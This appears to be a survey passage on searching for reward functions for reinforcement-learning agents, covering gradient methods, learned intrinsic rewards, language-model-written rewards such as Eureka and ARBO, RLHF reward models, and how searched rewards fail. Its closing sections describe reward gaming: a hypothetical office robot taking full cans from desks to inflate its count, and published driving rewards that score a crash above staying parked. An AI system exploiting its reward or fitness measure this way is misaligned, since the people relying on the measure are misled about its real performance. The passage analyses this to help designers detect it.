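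In Marble Maze, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits that send it back to the start. One move in five slips sideways. The agent used Sparse Sampling, a planner that tries only a few possible outcomes of each action, in this case two. Searched rewards beat learned leaf scores at every planning horizon from one to four steps and came close to optimal behaviour. Sorg also solved these mazes exactly and used the true value of each position as the leaf score. With these perfect scores, an agent that planned one step ahead did better than one that planned three, because looking further ahead only added sampling errors.

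He then removed the slipping and switched to the UCT planner, which plans from simulated paths. He used 100 paths per move. General rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at all horizons up to 15 steps, and leaf scores helped less as the horizon grew. At horizon 5, leaf scores trained for this planner beat the true values, which supports the claim that the best correction depends on the planner's errors.

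In the maze, the general reward had many more parameters than the leaf score, which might explain part of its lead. Sorg removed this advantage in Othello by giving them 64 weights each, one per square. The leaf score counted the weighted pieces once, at the end of a simulated path, and the reward counted them after every move. Each learning agent played 50,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent that used the same horizon and the fitness-based reward.

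| Horizon (moves by either side) | Searched reward compared with leaf scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
| 16 | Better than every leaf score tested |
| 32 | No significant difference from the best leaf score found |

Sorg expected the result at horizon 2, because the route matters little when a path has only two moves. He suggests that at horizon 32, 100 simulated paths per move were too few for either method to correct the planner's errors. The evidence for general rewards in Othello therefore comes from the middle horizon, where the gain carried over to another opponent. The agent with the searched reward scored about 0.94 per game against the horizon-2 opponent, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. The horizon-2 agent with the best-known leaf score, learned by self-play, scored 0.88.

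### Differentiating through learning

A planner recomputes its behaviour from the reward at every step, but a learning agent's behaviour depends on every reward it has received. Computing the second factor in the chain rule for a learning agent therefore requires differentiating through all of its past updates.

Dabney and Barto did this for a whole lifetime in small worlds. They recorded a life, then worked backwards from the last step to the first. At each step they calculated how the reward had changed the agent's table of values, how the table had changed its choices, and how those choices had changed its fitness. They updated the reward once per complete life. In Hungry-Thirsty, they needed over 100 lives but only minutes of computing. In Boxes, their reward scored a total of 13,833 over 30 environments, compared with 13,374 for the reward found by exhaustive search. However, agents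 with their reward ate quickly in some layouts and failed to learn in others, because their search maximised total fitness and did not penalise uneven results.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to neural networks playing Atari video games. Fitness was the game score. The agent learned from the score plus λ times an intrinsic reward, which a second network computed from the screen and the action. After playing for a while, the agent updated its policy as usual:

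θ′ = θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the discounted total of both rewards after action a, and the last factor is the direction in which the policy π makes that action more likely. Since G contains the intrinsic reward, θ′ depends on η, and the second factor of the chain rule is

dθ′/dη = αλ · (discounted sum of ∇r_η after the action) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where r_η is the intrinsic reward and ∇r_η its slope with respect to η. The algorithm then estimates whether this shift in the policy would raise the game score and adjusts η accordingly. For example, if rewarding the approach to a ladder makes the agent climb more, and climbing leads to a higher score, that reward goes up. To avoid playing again with the new policy, the algorithm reuses the old experience and reweights it by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions.

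Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on several simulated robots. It improved results on most but not all tasks. For Atari, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the new parts of the agent and reported the best results, while the agent trained on the score alone used one standard set. Some of the apparent gain on Atari may therefore come from choosing the best of 24 combinations.

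### One reward for many lifetimes

The Atari method fits the reward to one agent in one game. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the full optimal reward problem, with a distribution of environments and a new, untrained agent in each lifetime.

Each life consists of many episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and the agent starts the next one with the policy it has learned so far. The agent trains only on the learned reward. The search scores that reward by lifetime return, the discounted total of the task's own rewards over all episodes.

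The reward function is a recurrent neural network, so it has memory. At each step, it takes the agent's whole history as input, including all past rewards from the task, and outputs one number. The reward for entering the same square can therefore change during the agent's lifetime, even though the reward function stays fixed. The policy takes only the current state as input.

Zheng and colleagues built four grid worlds to find out what such a reward would encode:

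| World | What the agent doesn't know at first | What the learned reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where the one invisible goal is | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC | What objects A, B and C pay | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one, and never touching B |
| Key-Box | What three boxes pay, and that they need a key | Fetching the key first, then exploring the boxes as in Random ABC |
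| Non-stationary ABC | That A and C swap payoffs every 250 episodes | Loosening the agent's habit shortly before each swap |

In Random ABC, A gives a reward between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, each drawn uniformly and fixed for the agent's lifetime. On average, A gives 0 and C gives 0.25, so an agent with one episode to live should go to C. An agent that tries both and keeps the better one averages about 0.40 per episode afterwards. A lifetime lasts 50 episodes, so trying A is worthwhile even though its reward may be negative. New agents trained with the learned reward did almost as well as a strategy that Zheng and colleagues had programmed by hand to try both and keep the better one.

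The learned reward encouraged exploration without an explicit curiosity term. In Empty Rooms, it stopped doing so once agents had found the only goal, presumably because every life in training had exactly one goal. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept agents exploring after that.

Key-Box supports the same conclusion as Hungry-Thirsty, in a world with more than three billion states. The key gives no reward, but the agent needs it to open any box. Agents that learned from the task's own reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best exploration. In Non-stationary ABC, the reward for the agent's favourite object turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which made the policy more random and so helped the agent adapt faster. But the swaps came at the same times in every life, so the network could learn the schedule. The experiment doesn't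 show that the network could prepare for a change at an unpredictable time.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The reward did much worse without the history as input. It also did worse in every world except Empty Rooms when they judged it by single episodes instead of whole lives, because an episode spent testing a bad object then counts only as a loss.

The comparison with ordinary agents gives the learned reward an advantage. Those agents start each life with no information about the distribution, while the reward network has been trained on it and also supplies a memory that their policies lack. The recency term gave the bird the same advantage on a smaller scale.

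### New bodies and new learning rules

A fairer comparison is with other methods that train across many lifetimes. RL² trains one recurrent network whose memory lets it adapt during a life, and MAML trains a starting policy that needs only a few updates to fit a new task. Agents trained by either method can already move around when a new life starts. The learned reward did better than MAML but worse than RL², although agents with the learned reward eventually reached a level similar to RL²'s.

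The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's movement actions in Random ABC, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. Both transferred policies did badly, but new agents still trained successfully with the learned reward. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves. It depends on where the agent goes, not on which action took it there, so a new agent can learn its own way to the right object.

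The same reward also helped Q-learning agents, though the search had used only actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together. This is consistent with the theory that the best reward depends on the learner, because the result shows only that the reward was useful to Q-learning agents. Zheng and colleagues didn't search for a reward specifically for Q-learning, so nobody knows how much better that one might have been. They tested all of these transfers in the same small room with the same three objects.

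### What the gradient misses

A life can contain thousands of policy updates, and tracing the effect of a reward through all of them usually takes too much computation. The Atari method traces the effect through only one update. The 2019 method traces it through five and adds a second network that estimates how much the agent will earn in the rest of its life. This estimate lets the search credit an exploratory episode whose benefits come much later, but the method still doesn't trace how a reward changes the agent's learning beyond those five updates.

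Computing the gradient over only one update could be a serious problem in Fish-or-Bait, where the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. The gradient would probably favour worms, because they add fitness immediately.

Dabney and Barto calculated gradients over an agent's whole lifetime and had a different problem. Working backwards multiplies many slopes together, and the product tended to become enormous or shrink to almost nothing. They also found that the search could stop at local optima, which are rewards that no small change would improve, and that these were more common in more complex worlds. In Fish-or-Bait, the best rewards for eating worms and for fishing have opposite signs, so a search that moves in small steps could settle on the first kind and never reach the second. An evolutionary search is more likely to jump from one to the other.

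If the agent never gains fitness, there is no gradient to follow. This happened often in Hungry-Thirsty with random starting rewards, and Dabney and Barto then had to take random steps until an agent ate.

Gradient methods also don't always reduce the amount of experience a search needs. Zheng and colleagues updated the reward network 200,000 times, using 64 parallel lives. In Random ABC, each update used about 20 steps from each life, or about 256 million steps in total. A life there lasts at most 500 steps, so the search used at least half a million lives. That is practical in a 5 × 5 room but would be far harder with agents that take millions of steps to train. In return, gradients let the search tune a reward network with thousands of parameters, which would be hopeless to do by trying candidates one at a time.

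### From rewards to whole update rules

All of these methods use two-level optimisation, in which an outer process adjusts something that an inner learning agent uses, such as its reward. Zheng and colleagues describe related work in which the outer process adjusts the discount factor, creates side tasks for the agent, or learns the objective that the agent's updates follow. Two methods of the last kind, ML³ and MetaGenRL, replace part of the learning rule instead of changing the reward.

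Zheng and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of RL². In both, a system with a memory changes its behaviour over a lifetime, and an outer process trains it to do so well. RL² leaves the outer process to discover the whole learning procedure, whereas the reward method fixes most of it in advance by requiring that the policy change only through ordinary policy-gradient updates. The comparison with RL² showed that this restriction reduces fitness somewhat when the new agent is just like the old ones, but it also allows the reward to be used with a different learner.

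## Reward search with large language models

Genetic programming alters reward programs at random, so it uses most of its lifetimes to test candidates that no programmer would have tried. Large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and code, can shorten the search. A model asked to write a reward for opening a drawer will usually include the distance from the gripper to the handle. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to write the candidates for the outer search. Developers also train language models themselves by reinforcement learning, which requires choosing a reward for an agent that writes text.

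### The loop in Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that most later methods follow. They start from Singh and colleagues' definition of the problem and use the language model GPT-4 in the outer search:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words and the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot senses. The code contains no reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each made up of named components.
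3. A new agent trains from scratch on each reward, and the fitness function scores it.
4. The best reward goes back to GPT-4 with a report that lists the fitness and the value of every component at ten points in training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each and trained 400 agents. Each search took less than a day on eight graphics processors.

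In one published example, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible. During training, the reward component for speed rose from 1 to over 200, while the component for upright posture stayed near 3.3. Given these values, GPT-4 wrote that the posture component was having little effect, rescaled both components and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, though each score came from a single training run. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness values as feedback, the average score on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%.

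### Comparison with rewards written by people

The 29 test tasks covered ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine came from a standard collection, and the other 20 required two robot hands to do things like catch an object or pour from a kettle. The human-written rewards came with the tasks, and the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human ones on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 tasks (83%). In the abstract, Ma and colleagues give 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperforms experts, so this figure seems to include ties. They also report an average improvement of 52%, on a scale where the fitness-based reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few very large scores would not dominate.

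The task designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka could choose among 400 candidates by their fitness on the same task used for the comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward, so a single lucky training run can't explain the results.

The Eureka researchers also tried starting the search from the human-written reward, which did better than either that reward or ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. In the kettle task, one revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. They suggest that people generally know which facts a reward should depend on but are less good at combining them. The early exhaustive searches had a similar division of work, in which researchers chose hunger and thirst as the inputs and the search found the reward values.

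### Rewards that disagree with the human ones

To check whether GPT-4 had only rewritten familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues computed the Eureka reward and the human reward at every step of each agent's training and correlated the two. On the nine standard tasks, most correlations were weak, although most of the Eureka rewards did better than the human ones. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks.

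Two of the published rewards have negative correlations. The reward for turning an object in a robot hand has a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45, and the reward for opening a drawer with a robot arm has a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98. The second score means that Eureka improved on the fitness-based reward by about 12 times as much as the human reward did, perhaps partly because the human reward improved on it only a little.

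A negative correlation doesn't mean that a reward works against the task. The drawer reward is

1/(1 + 20d) + e^(−20g) + e^(20x)

where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, g is the combined distance of its two fingers from the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open. The fitness function counts the drawer as open above x = 0.39. There the last term is about 2,400, while neither of the others can exceed 1. So this reward points at the designer's goal, but it also rises with every bit of progress, which the fitness function doesn't.

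The reward for the robot hand is stranger, because the published code contains mistakes. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The code multiplies the object's numbers by the target's and adds up the products. The sum, q, is 1 or −1 when the object is at the target orientation and 0 when it is half a turn away. The rotation part of the reward is e^(−0.5·min(q, 1 − q)), and a comment beside it wrongly claims that the minimum always lies between 0 and 1. The resulting values are:

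| q | Object's position | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the target | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | At the target | 1.65 |

An object half a turn away can therefore earn as much as one at the target. However, the reward has only two peaks, both at the target, which may be why it still works. A programmer would struggle to justify this formula, but the search tests only whether agents trained on it do well.

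*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a better measure of similarity, EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model-written rewards from Eureka and two other methods were close to the human-written reward, at a distance of about 0.2. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 once shaping is removed. The result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' finding, because the two studies used different tasks and sampled steps differently.

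More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the human-written one on these tasks. Closeness to the human-written reward also had almost no correlation with fitness, with rank correlations of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of movement tasks.

### Randomised physics and human judges

A robot trained in a simulator often fails in the real world because friction, weight or motor strength differs slightly from the simulation. *DrEureka* (2024) addresses this with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated physics during training. It first runs Eureka's search with an added instruction to reward smooth and stable movement. It then finds the range of each physical quantity over which the trained policy still succeeds. The language model proposes how widely to vary each quantity within these ranges, and new agents train under its proposals and are then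 tested on a real robot. One task was to keep a four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball.

This introduces a distribution of environments, but only after the search has chosen the reward. Solving the optimal reward problem would require scoring each candidate reward across the whole range of physics, which would take much more computation.

Eureka also needs a fitness function that a computer can evaluate. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, a 2025 paper, calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance. Every method for the optimal reward problem has the same limitation, since the problem takes fitness as given. Nobody has a satisfactory fitness formula for a task such as driving well.

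*REvolve* (2024) measures fitness with human judgments instead of a formula. People watch videos of two trained agents and choose the better one, and a chess-style Elo rating converts their choices into fitness scores. They can also add comments, which GPT-4 receives when it revises or combines rewards. The search keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands, and a new reward joins its island only if its fitness is at least the island's average.

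Ma and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which a person's written comments replaced Eureka's automatic report. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one trained on Eureka's best reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

RDA, a 2026 method, again removes people from the search. A model that can interpret images rates frames from a video of each agent, so the search never uses the fitness score.

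### Which search method is best?

*RF-Agent* (2026) arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree and balances extending the best branches against trying neglected ones. Its language model can change a reward's structure, adjust the reward's weights, combine it with a successful reward, reason about the path that led to it, or propose a deliberately different one.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) argues that such fixed rules waste information. In one tree search with 128 candidates, 79% of the rewards never influenced a later one. The paper's method, ARBO, gives a language model a folder containing every reward tried so far, with its score, training curves and any error messages. The model looks up what it needs, keeps notes and writes the next batch of rewards. It can't change the scores, and a fixed rule outside the model's control determines when it must refine the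 best reward and when it must start afresh.

One experiment compared ARBO with five other methods on ten of the two-handed tasks. The five were Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R★ (which alternates between changing a reward's structure and tuning its numbers) and ShinkaEvolve (a general tool for evolving programs). Every method used the same language model and up to 128 rewards per task.

| Reward | Average success rate |
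|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 0.014 |
| R★ | 0.640 |
| REvolve (without human judges) | 0.655 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ARBO | 0.918 |

The fitness-based reward gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so an untrained pair of hands almost never receives any feedback. Even the worst search method does far better than this baseline. Li and colleagues report that ARBO scores 29.9% higher than the average of the other five methods, but its advantage over Eureka, the best of them, is 16%. Each score is the best that the search found, so the scores are somewhat too high for every method.

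In traffic-light control, where agents receive feedback at every step, all methods reached nearly the same final performance. ARBO's largest lead was in running a power grid, where most of the other methods never produced an agent that completed a scenario.

*A Bird's-Eye View* compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, again without human judges, was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. REvolve had come second to last in Li and colleagues' comparison, but the two studies used different language models, tasks and budgets, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

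The same study tested 30 design choices, some taken from existing methods and some new, by switching them on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as fitness
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation.

ERA-U combines RDA with a few simple choices. In an overall ranking that included the published methods, it came second, although its search never used the fitness score. ERA-S, which differs only in ranking candidates by the reward supplied with the task, came first.

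### How much comes from the search?

A language model may write good rewards because of what it learned in training, or because it uses the results of earlier attempts. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 rewards at once, without feedback. The best of these did worse than the best reward from two rounds of 16 with feedback in between.

In *A Bird's-Eye View*, feedback mattered less. With a budget of 16 rewards, results on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks were about the same however the rewards were divided into rounds. On three harder tasks, a single round of 16 did worst. With a budget of 80, one round without feedback had nearly the same average success rate as ten rounds of eight. Success was already close to the maximum on most of these tasks, which left little room for a difference. Later rounds also mostly adjusted the weights of existing components,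 which fits the unchanging EPIC distances.

In Li and colleagues' ablations, feedback mattered more on harder tasks. Removing parts of ARBO, such as its notes, records or rule for starting afresh, reduced the gain by an average of 6% on traffic lights, 35% on the two-handed tasks and 58% on the power grid. On the power grid, a standard coding assistant with the same language model and budget achieved less than half of ARBO's gain. So the model's knowledge seems to be enough where its first attempts already work, while feedback helps where they mostly fail.

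The search can't always make up for a weak model, though. ARBO gained almost nothing with a model that doesn't reason before it answers. Eureka's rewards were worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but they still matched or beat human-designed ones on most of the standard tasks.

Some of the model's knowledge may also come from solutions it saw during training. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to know their tasks well, because both collections of tasks appeared at about the time its training data ended, or later. That argument doesn't apply to newer models. *A Bird's-Eye View* withholds the human-written rewards from the model but acknowledges that public information about the tasks may have been in its training data.

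### The cost of a search

Language models have cut the number of candidates from thousands to dozens, so training the agents now takes nearly all of the computing time. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, a search for a robot-arm reward took about five hours on eight processor cores, and one for a humanoid reward took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. One method, CARD, trained about a tenth as many agents as the others. Its results were worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

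Other methods try to avoid training agents on bad rewards. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, screens candidates first with simple rules and then with short trials of a small model, and trains full agents only on the candidates that pass. This saves computation only if these tests predict the result of full training. A reward whose benefit appears late, like the one for fishing in Fish-or-Bait, could fail an early test. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards and keeps the best result of three searches, which together train about as many agents as a single Eureka search.

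### Mostly one task at a time

Nearly all of these searches choose a reward for one task and then test it on the same task. Starting positions and targets often vary at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a single sequence of movements. But the search and the test draw them from the same distribution. Ma and colleagues' results therefore show that Eureka can find a good reward for each of 29 tasks, but not that the reward for one cabinet would work for another.

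The power-grid experiment tested agents on 16 scenarios they hadn't trained on, but the search chose its reward using the scores on those scenarios, so the scenarios weren't an independent test of the reward. DrEureka's test on a real robot is more demanding because the robot differs from every simulation, though it mainly tests the reward and randomised training together.

*A Bird's-Eye View* tests its search procedure on unseen tasks. ERA-U was developed on four tasks, and the two ERA methods still ranked first and second when the comparison excluded those four, and also when it excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development. Each new task still needed its own search.

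### When the agent is a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. People's actual preferences serve as the fitness measure. Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

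Razin and colleagues argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model needs more than accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the language model currently produces, which leaves the language model very little to learn from.

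A small case shows the effect. Suppose there is one question with three possible answers, and training can adjust the probability of each separately. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and f(y) its true value, and let r̄ and f̄ be the averages over the model's current answers. With a softmax policy and very small gradient steps, the average true value changes at the rate

Σ_y p(y)² · (r(y) − r̄) · (f(y) − f̄)

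This rate is close to zero if the rewards of the common answers are all close to r̄. The proof by Razin and colleagues uses squared probabilities and differences from the average reward in the same way, and adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Answer | True value | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Evasive | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| False | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

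The accurate reward ranks all three pairs correctly. The inaccurate one wrongly puts the false answer above the evasive one, so it gets two out of three. The rate of improvement at the start of training depends on what the language model tends to say:

| Current answers (correct, evasive, false) | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.0016 | 0.120 |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | 0.060 | −0.059 |

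The first model rarely gives false answers, so it mainly needs to learn that correct answers are better than evasive ones. The accurate reward separates these by only 0.01. The model improves about 73 times as fast with the inaccurate reward, whose mistake is in how it scores false answers. The second model often gives false answers, so the same mistake makes it worse, and it learns better with the accurate reward.

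Part of the gap is due to scale, since multiplying all the accurate rewards by a constant would speed up training. Some training methods correct for this by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. In the first row, that would reduce the factor from 73 to about 10. A gap remains because nearly all the variation in the accurate reward comes from the rare false answers.

With unlimited training and no penalty, the first model would learn to give the correct answer under either reward. In practice, training is short, and the penalty can outweigh a difference of 0.01. The language model is therefore a bounded agent, and the best reward for it depends on its current behaviour, as the best reward for a Q-learning agent depended on its lifetime and settings.

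### Errors that help, and searching for them

Researchers at Princeton extend this argument in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). They sort a reward's errors by their effect on the true reward during training and find that some do no harm and others help. For example, a model can get stuck giving mediocre answers because better ones have become so rare that it hardly learns from them. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre answers low can keep the model from settling on them.

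Some proposed measures of reward models take into account how harmful each error is. These usually predict a language model's performance after training better than the reward model's accuracy does, though still imperfectly. They could serve as a first test of candidate rewards that takes little compute, but the results depend heavily on the starting model and the learning algorithm, so a developer would have to repeat the test after changing either.

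*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) automates the outer search. One model, the proposer, writes several reward programs from ready-made parts. A second model trains under each program, and its performance on separate validation problems becomes the proposer's reward. This changes the proposer's weights, so it can learn over many rounds which kinds of reward work, whereas Eureka's GPT-4 receives the results of earlier attempts only as text in its prompt.

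Scoring rewards on validation problems stops the search from favouring a reward that only helps the second model memorise its training problems. But the proposer is trained to do well on the validation set, so measuring how well its rewards work on new problems requires a third set that neither model has used.

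## How a searched reward fails outside the conditions of the search

A search shows that a reward works for one agent, in one distribution of environments, by one measure of fitness. If a designer later gives the same reward to a newer algorithm, or uses it in buildings that the search never sampled, the guarantee that the best reward does at least as well as the fitness-based one no longer applies.

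### One set of rewards, several learners

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much the ranking of rewards depends on the learner. They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes, the same fitness measure and the same kind of four-number reward. They dropped the rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water and report that 5,196 remained.

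They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, then repeated the training with other values of the discount factor γ or the learning rate α. They scored each reward by the total fitness over the whole of training, so a reward scored lower if agents learned slowly with it. They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. That comparison covered only 107 rewards because these three algorithms take minutes to train.

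Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
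| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, because with only ten runs per reward, two rankings from the same learner would also differ. But in 16 of 18 tests with 1,000 runs each, the best reward for one setting did significantly better in that setting than a top-three reward from another.

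One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 the rest of the time. Agents with γ = 0.8 spent about 94,000 steps of their training fed, while agents with γ = 0.99 spent only about 13,000. Optimistic starting values probably explain this, since a constant −1 per step has the same effect as raising the starting values by 5 at γ = 0.8 and by 100 at γ = 0.99. An increase of 100 is well above anything the agent can earn, so the agent would spend much of its training learning that every action is worse than its starting value suggested.

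The theory predicts that the best reward depends on the agent, but not that the rankings would have so little in common. Surprisingly, the best rewards also lacked the thirst penalty that had been decisive in 2009. At γ = 0.99, the best was a fitness-based reward of 0.5 for being fed and −0.05 for being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. The Q-learning agents trained for 400,000 steps, more than five times the original lifetime, which may be why they needed less help from the reward.

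### Thirty people write a reward

People who adjust a reward by hand can overfit it in the same way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, work on Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best agents would earn their designers an extra $10.

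The participants tried 4.1 rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the fitness-based reward, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

The researchers calculated the best policy under each final reward and measured its fitness. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were at neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were at opposite corners. The task was to write one reward for all layouts.

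One participant thought that being free of thirst was better than being fed, and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Most participants (83%) likewise rated how good each situation seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so a small reward the agent can collect on every step may outweigh a large one it has to travel for.

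Booth and colleagues also count 15 of 22 participants (68%) as having overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. They trained standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN on every reward a participant had tried. They called the final reward overfitted if any discarded reward beat it by 20,000 fed steps, out of a possible million, under any of the three algorithms. This test is easy to fail, because someone who tried four rewards had nine chances to do so, and a final reward that was best on average could still count as overfitted. But some differences were very large. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

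### Higher rewards for crashing than for staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for similar problems in published work. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded following rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. The eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward had all used trial and error.

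Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher total. A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. If a car gets 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses C for a crash, crashing halfway earns 5 − C and staying parked earns 0, so the crash scores higher whenever C is below 5.

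A larger penalty can still be far too small. Under this reward, driving pays as long as the car averages more than C kilometres between crashes, so a penalty of 20 approves of a crash every 20 kilometres or so. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest would accept a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this matters less.)

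These rewards may still have served their purpose of getting one learner to drive acceptably in one simulator. Most of the papers with rules of thumb in their rewards compared the trained cars by other measures. Such a reward becomes dangerous when somebody treats it as a description of good driving and gives it to a learner that is better at maximising it.

### Testing on more learners and more environments

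A search can sample learners as well as environments, and choose the reward with the highest average fitness over both. This takes more computation, since each additional learner needs its own lifetimes, and the chosen reward will probably do worse with any one learner than a reward made for that learner. Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, which is the same as keeping fitness and reward separate. They also point out that automated methods usually settle the reward first and tune the other settings afterwards, which may miss the best combination.

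A search that samples more environments is more likely to include some where a given reward fails. If a reward fails badly in 5% of environments, a search that samples 12 environments has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of missing all of the failures, while one that samples 100 has a chance of only 0.6%. Testing the chosen reward on environments that the search didn't use gives an unbiased estimate of its average fitness, but if they come from the same distribution, the test doesn't measure how the reward performs outside it.

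He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, present a method that searches for environments in which the current reward may lead to bad behaviour. The designer revises the reward after seeing them. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than picking environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. One nearly empty road with two other cars was useful because the self-driving car crashed there.

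Whether a searched reward works in new conditions also depends on the features it uses. Zheng and colleagues' reward for Random ABC still worked when the controls were reversed because it depended only on where the agent went.

### When the fitness measure is wrong

Testing a reward on fresh lifetimes does not help if the fitness measure is wrong. Suppose the office manager measures fitness by counting the cans that her robot brings in. Under one candidate reward, the robot drives back and forth to collect a bonus for entering corridors. It is exploiting its reward, but the search rejects this candidate because the robot brings in few cans. Under another candidate, the robot takes full cans from people's desks. The count goes up, so the search keeps that reward, and tests on fresh lifetimes will confirm the high score.

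A search that tries more candidate rewards is more likely to select one that scores well because of an error in the fitness measure. Suppose one candidate in a thousand benefits from such an error and outscores every candidate that doesn't. A search of 16 candidates has a 1.6% chance of selecting one that does, a search of 400 has a 33% chance, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to select one.

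Reward searches have already produced mild failures because the fitness measure left out something that people cared about. Dabney and Barto's search for high total fitness in Boxes produced agents that failed in some layouts. Most people who watched Ma and colleagues' humanoids preferred a runner slightly slower than the one that won the search.

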